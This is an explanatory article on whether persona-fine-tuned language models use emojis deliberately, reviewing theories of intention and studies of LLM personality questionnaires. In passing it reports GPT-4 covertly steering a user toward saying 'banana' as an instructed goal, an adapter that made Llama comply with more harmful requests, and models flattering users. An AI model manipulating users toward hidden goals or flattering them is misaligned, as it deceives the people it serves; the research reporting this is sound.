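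They give several reasons. Many of the tokens a model processes are fragments that mean nothing on their own. The token for "bat" gets the same list of numbers whether the writer meant the animal or the sports equipment. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers marks them as language. Training rewards predicting tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token. And each token comes from a partly random draw, whereas a person choosing between two wordings is choosing how to express the same thought.

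The argument about "bat" is weaker than it looks. A token starts with the same numbers everywhere, but Stone and Stojnić explain that each later layer recomputes them using the surrounding text, so the same word can end up with different numbers in different sentences. It remains open whether those numbers represent the animal, but researchers can investigate this. This also matters for emojis, because if a model's representation of cheerfulness explained its smiling faces, the model would meet much of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition of an implicit intention.

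Stone and Stojnić nevertheless agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, though for different reasons. A reward model scores texts, but nothing guarantees that texts that get a particular idea across will consistently score higher. The scores reflect the average preferences of paid raters, not the current reader's state of mind. Researchers also still dispute whether chatbots track what a reader believes or exploit shallow cues that make it seem so. Stone and Stojnić think that adding instructions, search results or step-by-step reasoning doesn't change this, because the same scoring still guides the choice of text.

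On the other side, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue for what they call the "Whole Hog Thesis". According to Stone and Stojnić, the thesis is that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that asserts, asks, believes and wants. People make sense of ChatGPT by attributing such states to it, and Cappelen and Dever think these attributions work too well for philosophers to dismiss. They point out that the impression of a mind fades quickly with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but survives long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that even when a model is consistent, this doesn't show the attributions are right. A better imitation would produce the same impression. Stone and Stojnić add that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be if ChatGPT had one.

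Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend a weaker claim. They argue that a speaker can refer to someone merely by belonging to a community that uses the name. For example, a student who knows of the mathematician Peano only from one false sentence can still refer to him. If this requires an intention, it is a very minimal one, and they see no clear argument either way on whether language models can have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention to speak as others do would not determine which meaning of "bat" a speaker intended.

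Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier, whose copies have meaning because the original did. They add that the model is sensitive to whether its text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond by imagining a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same proportions, but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights and write the same answers, so its output must depend on statistics and not on meaning. This is a good argument about the three models in the emoji study, which learned from text alone. It is less convincing for a model that also learns from pictures, since a change in what "bat" means would change which pictures appeared with the word.

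Stone and Stojnić think that a chatbot's output has meaning without any intention behind it. They describe a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The nurse gives a patient a test at four. The doctor didn't intend this, yet the message had a meaning and the nurse understood it correctly. Similarly, a smiling face in a chatbot's answer can convey cheerfulness by convention while the chatbot means nothing by it. This seems right, and it implies that readers' correct understanding of an emoji is no evidence that the model intended it.

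Nearly all of this dispute concerns the communicative claim, which is stronger than the emoji study needs. A model could produce emojis because they make it seem outgoing, even if it didn't understand that readers can recognise intentions. Similarly, the whistling man doesn't want anyone to recognise his intention.

### The model and the character

An intention may also belong to a character the model plays rather than to the model itself. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has warned against applying words such as "believes" and "intends" to AI systems in their ordinary sense. In 2023 he and his colleagues proposed that a chatbot plays a character, and that what we say about its beliefs and wishes describes that character. In a guessing game, for instance, the chatbot may say it has thought of an object. The character then has an object in mind, but the model may not have settled on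 one, and generating its final answer again can reveal a different object.

A rough comparison is a novelist writing messages for an outgoing character. The character adds smiling faces so that friends will find him warm. The novelist, whatever her own mood, is trying to make him convincing. If the extraverted copy of LLaMA-2 continues text as an outgoing person would write it, the emojis may be deliberate on the character's part, but the model may have no aim of its own, not even to make the character convincing.

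This would reconcile Jain and colleagues' conclusion with their warning to users. However, a good enough portrayal of someone who uses emojis on purpose will include leaving them out when they serve no purpose, so behaviour alone may not distinguish the portrayal from deliberate use. That distinction matters a good deal to anyone asking whether the model can have aims, though hardly at all to a company that wants to control a chatbot's emojis.

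### Would the agent still do it if the outcome were assured?

Under a more practical definition, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. She wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow regardless, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew that the fire would destroy it.

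Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had made this idea exact. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of an act a, which is the value to the agent of each possible result, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. The agent intends to affect an outcome by doing a if the outcome belongs to some set O for which

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have left it)

where a′ ranges over the alternatives, and no smaller part of O makes the statement true. Once someone guarantees the outcomes in O, in other words, some alternative is at least as good as what the agent did.

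Sets of outcomes are needed because a person can have more than one reason to act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. If he gains 100 units of utility from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's, he intends only to kill Rufus. Now suppose each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Checking one death at a time would therefore give the absurd result that he intended neither. He loses his reason to plant the bomb only if both deaths are certain to happen anyway, so the set contains both, and he intended both.

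A model could also use emojis both to seem extraverted and because they please users. It would then keep using them even if readers already knew it was extraverted, which would show only that seeming extraverted wasn't its sole reason.

The answer also depends on how the analyst describes the situation. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's cases, someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one person and stops before reaching five others. The agent intended the collision but not the death if the analyst treats them as separate events, but intended the death if the analyst treats them as one. For emojis, the analyst must separate "the response contains a smiling face" from "the reader takes the writer to be extraverted". Otherwise, no test can distinguish a liking for smiling faces from using them to seem extraverted.

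The choice of alternatives also matters. Comparing a smiling face with no emoji might reveal an intention to seem outgoing, while comparing it with a party hat might reveal only a preference for one kind of cheerfulness over another.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had said that an agent intends to bring about the best outcome it considers possible. Ward and colleagues changed this definition in two ways. One was to count only outcomes that the agent believes it can affect. In their example, an app chooses videos to keep a user watching. The best outcome for the app is that the user falls asleep with the videos running, and the older definition counts this as intended even though the app cannot cause it.

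Their other change makes the definition usable on systems whose beliefs and values nobody can read. Let M be a situation and Γ(M) what the system does in it. The system intends an outcome, in the behavioural sense, if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with the outcome fixed)

again with the smallest set of outcomes that makes the difference. So an experimenter can guarantee the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues prove that this agrees with their definition in terms of beliefs and utilities on two conditions. The system must choose the best available behaviour under every such change, and it must depart from its usual behaviour only when doing so is strictly better. No language model meets these conditions exactly. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be informative, because it adapts to a wide range of tasks.

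### Trying the definition on real systems

Their first example is a game-playing program. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs from left to right, avoiding obstacles, to reach a coin at the far end. Other researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the end, and then put the coin directly in front of the character. The program ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. Since putting the coin within easy reach didn't change the program's behaviour, getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its running. A program trained with coins in varied places went for the coin wherever it was, so by the same test it intended to get it.

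This result also weakens Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that a model trained to predict tokens could at most intend to predict tokens. In training, the CoinRun program earned its reward by collecting coins, but it learned to run to the right. So we can't simply infer a system's aim, if it has one, from its training task.

Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4. A user said they thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised chewing an aspirin, with a caution about allergies. Under the behavioural definition, this change in advice is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

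In another trial, the instructions gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana", and the user asked what to have for breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 stopped hinting and agreed that a banana was a great choice. If the question mentioned an apple, it kept hinting at the banana. The apple case makes the demonstration more convincing because it shows that GPT-4 wasn't merely responding to the name of any fruit. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana". Ward and colleagues count getting the user to say "monkey" as intended too.

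These demonstrations are single exchanges, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would respond the same way. The researchers judged by eye whether two replies differed in meaning. GPT-4 also had an explicit goal in its instructions in the banana trials, whereas the emoji models had none.

The last demonstration went wrong. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, which they named. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named one. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the added sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Under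 either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive.

### A worked test for the emojis

Nobody seems to have run such a test on persona-tuned models, but it would take few resources. The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented.

An extraverted copy of the model answers 200 questions and uses an emoji in 198 of them, a rate of 0.99. The researcher then asks the same questions with one of three short notes attached. The first says that the page already introduces the writer to readers as a lively, outgoing person. The second says that the reader's screen leaves out all emojis. The third is a control that should make no difference, and says that the reader's screen has a blue background.

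| Note attached to the question | Rate if the emojis have a purpose | Rate if they are a habit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The screen has a blue background | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Readers already know that the writer is outgoing | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| The reader's screen shows no emojis | 0.30 | 0.97 |

In the last two rows, an emoji makes little or no difference to whether the reader finds the writer outgoing. If the copy uses emojis to seem outgoing, it has little or no reason to use them there. A fall in its emoji rate from 0.99 to 0.30 would therefore suggest purpose, since a drop that large is very unlikely to be chance. A rate of 0.97 would suggest habit, since the drop is only four answers out of 200 and well within chance. A rate in between, such as 0.70, would suggest a habit with some sensitivity to the reader.

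A high emoji rate in the row where readers already know about the trait is weak evidence of habit. People keep smiling at friends who already know they are cheerful, and a model that uses emojis on purpose might likewise keep using them. The note about the screen gives a clearer test, because an emoji that readers can't see can't convey anything to them.

A high rate could also mean that the copy failed to take in the note. Intention depends on what an agent believes, and a small model trained on 800 short answers in a single format may largely ignore anything unusual in a question. The researcher should therefore ask the copy, in a separate question, what the reader will see. If it can't answer correctly, the test provides no evidence about purpose.

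### Could a learned rule produce the same fall?

A fall to 0.30 could also result from instruction tuning, which trains chat models to accommodate users. A note that the reader can't see emojis is very close to a request to leave them out, and the model may simply have learned that emojis are rare after text of this kind. That would explain the whole fall without any link between emojis and extraversion. Ward and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that, under their behavioural definition, any system that adapts may count as having intent, which would include a very broad range of systems. A note can also change what the model is doing when the researcher wanted only to fix an outcome, as the explosives case shows.

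To control for part of this, the researcher could train another copy on neutral answers that all contain an emoji, so that it has the habit but no particular personality. If its emoji rate also falls to about 0.30 when the reader can't see emojis, the fall reflects ordinary accommodation. Only an extra fall in the extraverted copy would be related to the trait.

A more telling test would be to look at what replaces the emojis. If the copy is only following a rule to leave them out, the rest of the answer should stay the same. If it uses emojis to seem outgoing, a note saying that the reader can't see them should make it compensate with exclamation marks, jokes or warmer wording. Judges who see only the words of each answer should then find these answers more outgoing than its usual ones. A note saying that readers already know the writer is outgoing would give it no reason to compensate.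 The two notes would then lower the emoji rate equally but affect the words differently, which a simple rule about emojis would not explain.

The best reply to the objection is to add situations that training text is unlikely to have covered. The note might say that people in this office use the smiling face for bad news and a picture of a teapot for high spirits. An extraverted copy that uses emojis because they convey its trait should then switch to teapots. Or the note might say that the display removes exclamation marks but keeps emojis, and a copy with room for more emojis should then add them. One can always invent a separate rule for each result, but if the copy does whatever conveys extraversion in one unfamiliar situation after another, those rules amount to a single rule, "do what conveys extraversion". A system that follows that rule shows deliberate expression as defined here.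 Ward and colleagues' proof similarly ties behaviour to intention only for a system that adapts correctly to every change.

This reply will not satisfy everyone. On the role-play view, passing all these tests might show only how well the model portrays someone with a purpose. Davidson's climber shows that the right attitudes can cause the right behaviour by the wrong route, and even a varied record of behaviour leaves us to infer the route. A failure would be much easier to interpret. If a copy correctly stated that a reader couldn't see its smiling faces but kept using them anyway, it would be very hard to maintain that those emojis were there to tell the reader anything.

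## How does persona fine-tuning change answers to personality tests?

If fine-tuning gave LLaMA-2 an outgoing disposition, and the emojis were one way of expressing it, the disposition should also show up elsewhere, most obviously in the model's answers to a personality questionnaire. Training can push a model's scores nearly to the end of the scale, but a plain instruction in the prompt can move them almost as far. It is much less certain whether those scores correlate with anything else the model does.

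### How far the scores move

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, compared training with prompting directly. They wanted training text that reflects how people with different personalities write, so they began with 846,304 Facebook posts whose authors had Big Five scores. They fine-tuned one "expert" model per trait on these posts. An ordinary model then wrote replies to everyday social situations while an expert influenced each token:

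z = z(ordinary) + γ z(expert)

Each z is a model's list of raw scores for the possible next tokens, and γ sets the strength of the expert's influence. This method produced 100,000 short dialogues, half showing a high level of some trait and half a low level.

The researchers then used LoRA to train two sizes of LLaMA-3 on the dialogues. They trained some models with supervised fine-tuning, as in the emoji study, and others with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For DPO, the preferred reply in each pair showed the wanted level of the trait and the other reply showed the opposite. They also instructed models without this training to show the trait, for comparison. All the models took two questionnaires, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and a 120-item form of the longer IPIP-NEO. The table gives average scores across the five traits, on a scale from 1 to 5, for models meant to be high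 and low in a trait.

| Model and test | Instruction only: high / low | Supervised fine-tuning: high / low | DPO: high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, BFI | 4.7 / 2.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 4.6 / 1.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, IPIP-NEO | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.7 / 2.3 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, BFI | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, IPIP-NEO | 4.9 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

Without a persona, the smaller model scored close to 3 on everything. The instruction alone opened a gap of 2.4 to 3.5 points between high and low, out of a possible 4, and training widened it by at most 0.3. Li and colleagues conclude that training works better than prompting. That's true of most of these averages, but the advantage is small. (Ten sample dialogues in the prompt, with no training, did clearly worse than either: 4.1 and 2.2 for the larger model on the BFI.)

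The researchers also named the trait and its level in the prompt when they tested the trained models, because the training examples had the same layout. The scores therefore reflect the combined effect of training and instruction. The extraverted copy of LLaMA-2 got no such instruction, so we can't infer from these scores how far its training alone would have moved a questionnaire score.

Oddly, using DPO to train the study's smaller model for high or low neuroticism made a large difference to its neuroticism score on the BFI but almost none on the IPIP-NEO. The BFI scores were 3.5 for the high setting and 1.1 for the low one, while the IPIP-NEO scores were 3.8 and 3.7.

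Prompts can also adjust scores by finer degrees. When Serapio-García and colleagues prompted models to show a trait at one of nine levels, the rank correlation between the requested level and the IPIP-NEO score averaged at least 0.80 in eleven of twelve models. Scores for traits the prompts didn't mention stayed fairly stable.

Matching a whole personality profile is harder. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, fine-tuned five models on about 2,100 essays by people labelled high or low on each of five traits, which gives 32 possible profiles. Each model wrote an essay and then filled in the IPIP-NEO, and a profile counted as correct only if all five traits matched. Random guessing would get one of the 32 right on average. No fine-tuned model got more than two right. The best result was three, from a Gemma-7B with no persona training.

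Success on single traits can hide this kind of failure. If a method gets each trait right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), or for two or three profiles in 32. Rajput and colleagues also added half of the questionnaire, with suitable answers, to the training text, but the tuned models still got at most two profiles right on the other half.

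Fine-tuning reduced the spread of the questionnaire answers by roughly 15% to 33%, which Rajput and colleagues take as a gain in reliability. But they calculated the spread over all 32 personality types, so part of the reduction could mean that the tuned models gave more similar answers regardless of which type they were assigned. That would help explain why so few profiles were correct.

### Changes in style and in other skills

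Handa and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which means adding a persona vector while the model runs. They fine-tuned on the emoji study's training answers and scored the results with that study's classifier, so their "alignment" scores come from the classifier rather than a questionnaire. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and GAIA, a set of practical tasks for AI assistants. The table shows changes from each method's own starting point, averaged over the five traits.

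| Model and method | Alignment | MMLU | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, prompting | +0.69 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning | +0.74 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B, steering | +0.39 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, prompting | +0.65 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuning | +0.75 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

Fine-tuning produced the largest change in style. The results only partly support Handa and colleagues' claim that it also reduces task performance. Fine-tuning lowered Gemma's MMLU score no more than prompting did, though it lowered its GAIA score more, and LLaMA-3 lost almost nothing on either benchmark. Steering reduced performance the most, at least for Gemma. The researchers ran each benchmark once, on partial sets of questions, so small differences in scores are weak evidence.

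The averages hide large differences between traits. Openness rose by only 0.06 to 0.24, because the classifier already rated ordinary chat models as open. Prompting LLaMA-3 raised agreeableness by 0.32 and fine-tuning raised it by 0.95, so the classifier must have rated at least 95% of the fine-tuned answers as agreeable. In the emoji study, the same model trained on the same answers had reached only 0.485 for agreeableness. A single training run is evidently a poor guide to what persona fine-tuning does in general.

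### Can the answers be trusted?

Before a questionnaire can measure a trait, its items have to hang together. Psychologists often check this with Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σₜ²)

where k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i, and σₜ² is the variance of the total score. If the items for a trait rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the separate items do, and alpha approaches 1.

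Human studies get variation in answers by testing different people. To create variation in models' answers, Serapio-García and colleagues gave each of 18 models 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes". They combined each description with five wordings of the instructions and five of the answer scale, producing 1,250 simulated respondents per model. In PaLM, a Google base model with 62 billion weights, the reliability measure alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. In the instruction-tuned version, the reliability figures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s.

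The researchers also checked whether two questionnaires give similar results for the same respondent. The average correlation between the IPIP-NEO and the BFI was 0.90 for GPT-4o and for the largest instruction-tuned PaLM. It was 0.59 for LLaMA-2-7B-chat and 0.28 for an early version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, close relatives of the models that began using emojis. A questionnaire would have been a rather poor instrument for those two. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the peer-reviewed version of this work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025), therefore claims validity only for some models under specific prompts.

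Even consistent answers can be distorted, for example by a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. *Personality in weight space*, an anonymous and unpublished project page, reports the size of this tendency in one small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Before any persona training, the model's average rating on the BFI was 4.00, where 3 is neutral. It averaged 4.64 on the 28 ordinary items and 2.88 on the 16 reversed ones.

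Reversed items are meant to cancel out a model's tendency to agree with any statement, but they do so fully only when they make up half of a scale. Suppose a scale has eight ordinary items and two reversed ones, and fine-tuning raises the model's agreement with every statement by half a point. Each ordinary item then adds 0.5 to the total score and each reversed item subtracts 0.5, so the average rises by (8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5)/10 = 0.3. That is about the most that training added to prompting in BIG5-CHAT.

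The order of the options also affects a model's answers. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) introduced TRAIT, a test in which the model chooses which of several options suits a described situation. To reduce the effect of order, TRAIT presents the options in two arrangements and averages the model's probabilities for each option. If a model gave the extraverted option a probability of 0.7 in one arrangement and 0.5 in the other, its score would be 0.6. Serapio-García and colleagues gave every item separately so that earlier items could not influence later ones.

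Rewording a prompt can change which personal attributes most affect a model's answers. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a persona in the prompt changes the choice between two answers, A and B. They defined the persona effect as the difference in log odds, z = ln(p(A)/p(B)), when one attribute changes. If a cautious persona chooses A half the time and a bold one chooses it 73% of the time, the effect is about 1. They then estimated how strongly each of 57 attributes carried over from one prompt to another. The patterns for two wordings had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but only because all the attributes shared a large average. Without that average, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

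*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) reports that scores also shift with the order of items and the conversation so far. It warns that a persona may pass a questionnaire but not last through a long exchange.

Models also tend to describe themselves in flattering terms. Without a persona, the larger LLaMA-3 in BIG5-CHAT scored 4.0 for agreeableness and 2.3 for neuroticism on the IPIP-NEO. Its agreeableness score on the BFI was 4.6, so changing the test alone raised it by more than half a point. *Personality testing of large language models* likewise found prosocial profiles and limited stability over time.

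Instruction tuning seems partly responsible for how models answer personality tests. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found the tuned ones more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. They reported differences of about 1.5, 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, respectively. These figures seem to be coefficients from a regression that predicts which group a set of answers came from. Such coefficients don't measure the distance between groups, so only the directions are reliable. It is also debatable whether the shift is a distortion, since companies train assistants to be pleasant and calm, and an assistant that is pleasant answers accurately when it describes itself that way.

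### What a higher score can mean

Suppose a persona-tuned copy of a model answers 5 to "Am the life of the party", where the original answered 3. The copy may have acquired a general disposition that affects what it writes and chooses in many settings. It may instead have learned how an extravert fills in a form. Or it may only be imitating the gushing tone of its training answers, which makes the strongest option on any scale more probable.

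A model that had only learned to gush would also agree more with "Don't talk a lot", whereas a model that knew what extraverts are like would agree less. Reversed items like this can therefore expose imitation of tone. But even a good questionnaire can't separate an extraverted disposition from knowledge of how extraverts describe themselves, because both lead to the same answers on every item.

In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026), 22 models rated themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposite traits, one pair per prompt. The researchers compared the results with the public's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. In the self-ratings of closed commercial models, traits went together much as they do in fictional characters, and the nearest matches included the android Data from *Star Trek*. The profiles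 were coherent, but a model trained on a lot of text about helpful androids could produce such a profile from that text. Serapio-García and colleagues' validity tests have the same limit. They checked, for instance, that agreeable respondents scored low for aggression, but they measured aggression with another questionnaire.

Some training methods directly teach a model to describe its own personality, which is also what it does when it answers a personality questionnaire. The LessWrong forum post *persona cartography charting language model personality* describes LoRA adapters trained to raise or lower each Big Five trait. The training material included a statement in which the model describes itself as high or low in the trait, followed by rounds of self-reflection.

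### Do the answers predict conduct?

Han and colleagues tested this on twelve instruction-tuned models. To measure risk-taking, they used a task from psychology that asks how many of 32 cards to turn over when good cards earn points and bad cards lose them. To measure sycophancy, they had the model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion and checked whether it switched sides. Other tasks measured stereotyping and honesty about uncertainty. They used research on people to decide how each trait should relate to each task. For example, more extraversion should go with more risk-taking.

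Only about 24% of the associations between questionnaire scores and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in humans, where chance would give 50%. The share was higher for the larger models, at 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model, but only the last was clearly above chance. With twelve models tested, one such result could be luck. It could also mean that self-description matches behaviour more closely in larger models, in which case the emoji study's results may not apply to them, because the models it tested were small.

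The researchers then used prompts to give the models personas and tested how well the models' scores predicted whether a persona was present. For self-reported agreeableness, the regression coefficient was 3.95, which means that each one-standard-deviation increase in the score multiplied the odds that the agreeable persona was present by e³·⁹⁵, or about 52. For sycophancy, the coefficient was 0.03, which multiplied the odds by 1.03, no detectable effect. Results varied somewhat with the style of prompt, but the highest coefficient for sycophancy was 0.32, still a small effect compared with the change in self-description. Similarly, a self-control persona changed what the models said about their self-control but barely changed their risk-taking.

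The tasks may not be a good test of the persona. An agreeable person may be warm to someone and still disagree with them about a moral dilemma, so the failure to switch sides doesn't show that the persona was superficial. The study also used prompts rather than fine-tuning, which might change behaviour more.

BIG5-CHAT compares three versions of the larger LLaMA-3 that were made neurotic by instruction, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, though Li and colleagues don't present the comparison as a test of this question. All three got the top score of 5.0 for neuroticism on the BFI. Accuracy in mathematics was 59.8% with no persona, and it fell to 29.1% with instruction and 22.1% with DPO but barely changed with supervised fine-tuning, at 59.4%. In the tests' favour, Li and colleagues found that conscientious and agreeable personas generally reasoned better and neurotic ones worse, as studies of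 people would suggest. But a model may get sums wrong because it is acting the part of an anxious person.

*Personality in weight space* made the comparison closest to the emoji study's methods. For each of 100 trait words, the project trained a separate addition to Qwen3.5-4B, gave the resulting model the BFI, and had another language model rate that model's ordinary answers without knowing the trait. The correlation between questionnaire and rating was 0.40 for extraversion, 0.32 for conscientiousness, 0.04 for openness and −0.15 for agreeableness. Self-reported extraversion therefore accounted for about 16% (0.40 squared) of the variation in rated extraversion. Questionnaire neuroticism and rated emotional stability had a correlation of −0.23, which indicates weak agreement because the two scales run in opposite directions.

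In that project, training hardly changed the questionnaire scores. Models trained on extraverted words averaged 0.80 on the extraversion scale, which seems to run from 0 to 1, and those trained on the opposite words averaged 0.76. Yet when the additions for each end of each trait were averaged, ratings of the models' text changed most on the intended trait in seven of ten cases.

These additions changed the writing but barely changed the questionnaire answers, whereas the personas in Han and colleagues' study changed the questionnaire answers but barely changed behaviour. Either result alone might come from an insensitive measure, and Qwen's tendency to answer yes probably did make the questionnaire less sensitive here. Together, the results suggest that a model can learn how to describe a personality and how to write in its style somewhat separately. The project's results should be treated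 with caution because the project is anonymous and about 59% of its text samples broke off at a length limit.

Prama and colleagues also report a gap between models' self-ratings and their behaviour. The models they studied rate themselves as precise, kind and obedient, yet models are known to invent facts, flatter users and fail at assigned tasks. This is weaker evidence than a matched experiment, because a generally precise system can still make mistakes.

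### Evidence for a common source

Other results support the tests. Serapio-García and colleagues also used their trait prompts in a separate task, writing social media posts, and report that the four models they tested on it expressed the intended personality very well. This shows that questionnaire answers and writing can change together when the same prompt controls both, though the link comes from the prompt itself.

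The LessWrong project is more informative because its personas were in the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, all ten additions changed both the model's TRAIT answers and its personality as rated by a language-model judge from ordinary text. Additions also changed other behaviour. Gemma-3-27B tends to show frustration when given impossible puzzles over several turns. An addition that lowered neuroticism reduced this frustration, and one that raised neuroticism increased it. Lowering agreeableness in Llama made it comply with more harmful requests, which is surprising if agreeableness means obedience but less so if it includes concern for others.

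A control addition, trained to leave all five traits unchanged, still changed how often Llama wrongly apologised when a user challenged a correct answer. The change was almost as large as the one produced by the agreeableness addition. Some of a trait's apparent effect may therefore come from the training procedure.

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) wrote 500 pairs of reactions for each trait, with one reaction showing the trait and the other showing its opposite in the same situation. They then searched a model for internal features that were active for one kind of reaction but not the other. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the careless ones. After they reworded all the reactions, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature was not simply responding to particular words. For neuroticism,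 however, rewording reduced the difference between the two counts from 274 to 151.

When the researchers strengthened or weakened such a feature, the model's choices in TRAIT situations moved towards or away from the trait. The same changes improved some skills and worsened others on a separate test of social skills, in ways that resemble findings about people. This is the best evidence here that one internal cause can affect both test answers and conduct. But the model had no persona training, and both tests still consisted of text about social situations.

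Zhou and colleagues' results support a limited version of the same idea. They estimated how training had changed each attribute's effect on 181 questions, then predicted the effects on 45 new ones. Their predictions were more accurate when they allowed a separate change for each attribute and type of question, instead of one overall change in strength. The squared error fell by 3.1% of the total squared effect in Olmo 3 and by 1.3% in Qwen2.5. These gains are modest, but they show that persona effects can follow a pattern that extends to new questions. One model's pattern rarely helped to predict another model's effects.

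### From a moved score to the emojis

If the extraverted copy of LLaMA-2 took the BFI and scored 5 for extraversion, the score would show that training had affected its answers to the questionnaire. It would leave open whether one disposition lay behind both the answers and the emojis, because the score would be equally likely under two explanations. The copy might use emojis to convey an outgoing character, or training might have taught it to describe itself as outgoing and, separately, made emojis more probable after cheerful sentences.

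A score of 3 wouldn't be conclusive either. The additions to Qwen changed how the model wrote but had little effect on its questionnaire answers, so a copy could have an outgoing manner, deliberate or not, that its answers don't show.

Scaling the whole persona addition up and down, as the LessWrong project did, would reveal little about whether the questionnaire score and the emoji rate are connected. The addition contains everything the training taught, so even two unrelated lessons would grow and shrink together. A better experiment would be to train a copy of the model only on an extravert's questionnaire ratings, with no cheerful prose, and then ask it about bread. If it began to use emojis, the ratings and the emojis would have to be connected somewhere in the model. Even then, the trait could produce the emojis involuntarily, whether or not they conveyed anything to a reader.

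## Was the behaviour in the training data?

Jain and colleagues published their persona answers, and the first 80 (five on each of 16 topics) contain no emojis. But an emoji habit could have started earlier, in the pretraining or chat tuning of LLaMA-2 and Mistral.

### Where a habit can come from

Pretraining is the most obvious source of emoji use. People often use emojis on the web, so a model that learns to predict web text also learns where emojis tend to appear.

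Instruction tuning can teach a habit more directly, because its examples show how an assistant should answer. According to Microsoft Azure's *Llama 2 7b chat* page, LLaMA-2's chat version was tuned on data that included public instruction datasets and over a million new human-annotated examples. An 800-answer persona set is less than a thousandth of the size of that annotated set. Meta has kept the annotated examples private, so outsiders can't check how many emojis they contain.

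Preference tuning and reinforcement learning can also produce traits that nobody intended. If the scorers happen to give higher scores to responses with a certain turn of phrase, the model will use it more.

A habit can also come from text that other models wrote. Models produced most of the data for Llama 3's later training, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that "excessive use of emojis or exclamation points" was common in the data from early rounds. A model trained on such data could learn the same habit.

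The persona answers may have contributed too, even though they contain no emojis. Among the first 80 answers, 15 of the 16 extraverted ones have an exclamation mark (not counting the one in the band name Panic! at the Disco), compared with only one of the other 64. Exclamation marks and emojis often appear together in informal writing, so training on one could plausibly make the other more likely. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral used emojis most in its open persona, and none of the 16 open answers has an exclamation mark.

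### How likely was an emoji before persona training?

Jain and colleagues thought that persona fine-tuning had amplified emoji patterns from pretraining. To test this, they measured the probability that a particular smiling emoji would be the next token after a friendly message about a busy day that ended "I hope you're feeling good about everything".

| Version of the model | Mistral | LLaMA-2 |
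|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| Openness | 0.0026 | 0.0017 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.0022 | 0.0011 |
| Extraversion | 0.0063 | 0.0029 |
| Agreeableness | 0.0023 | 0.0013 |
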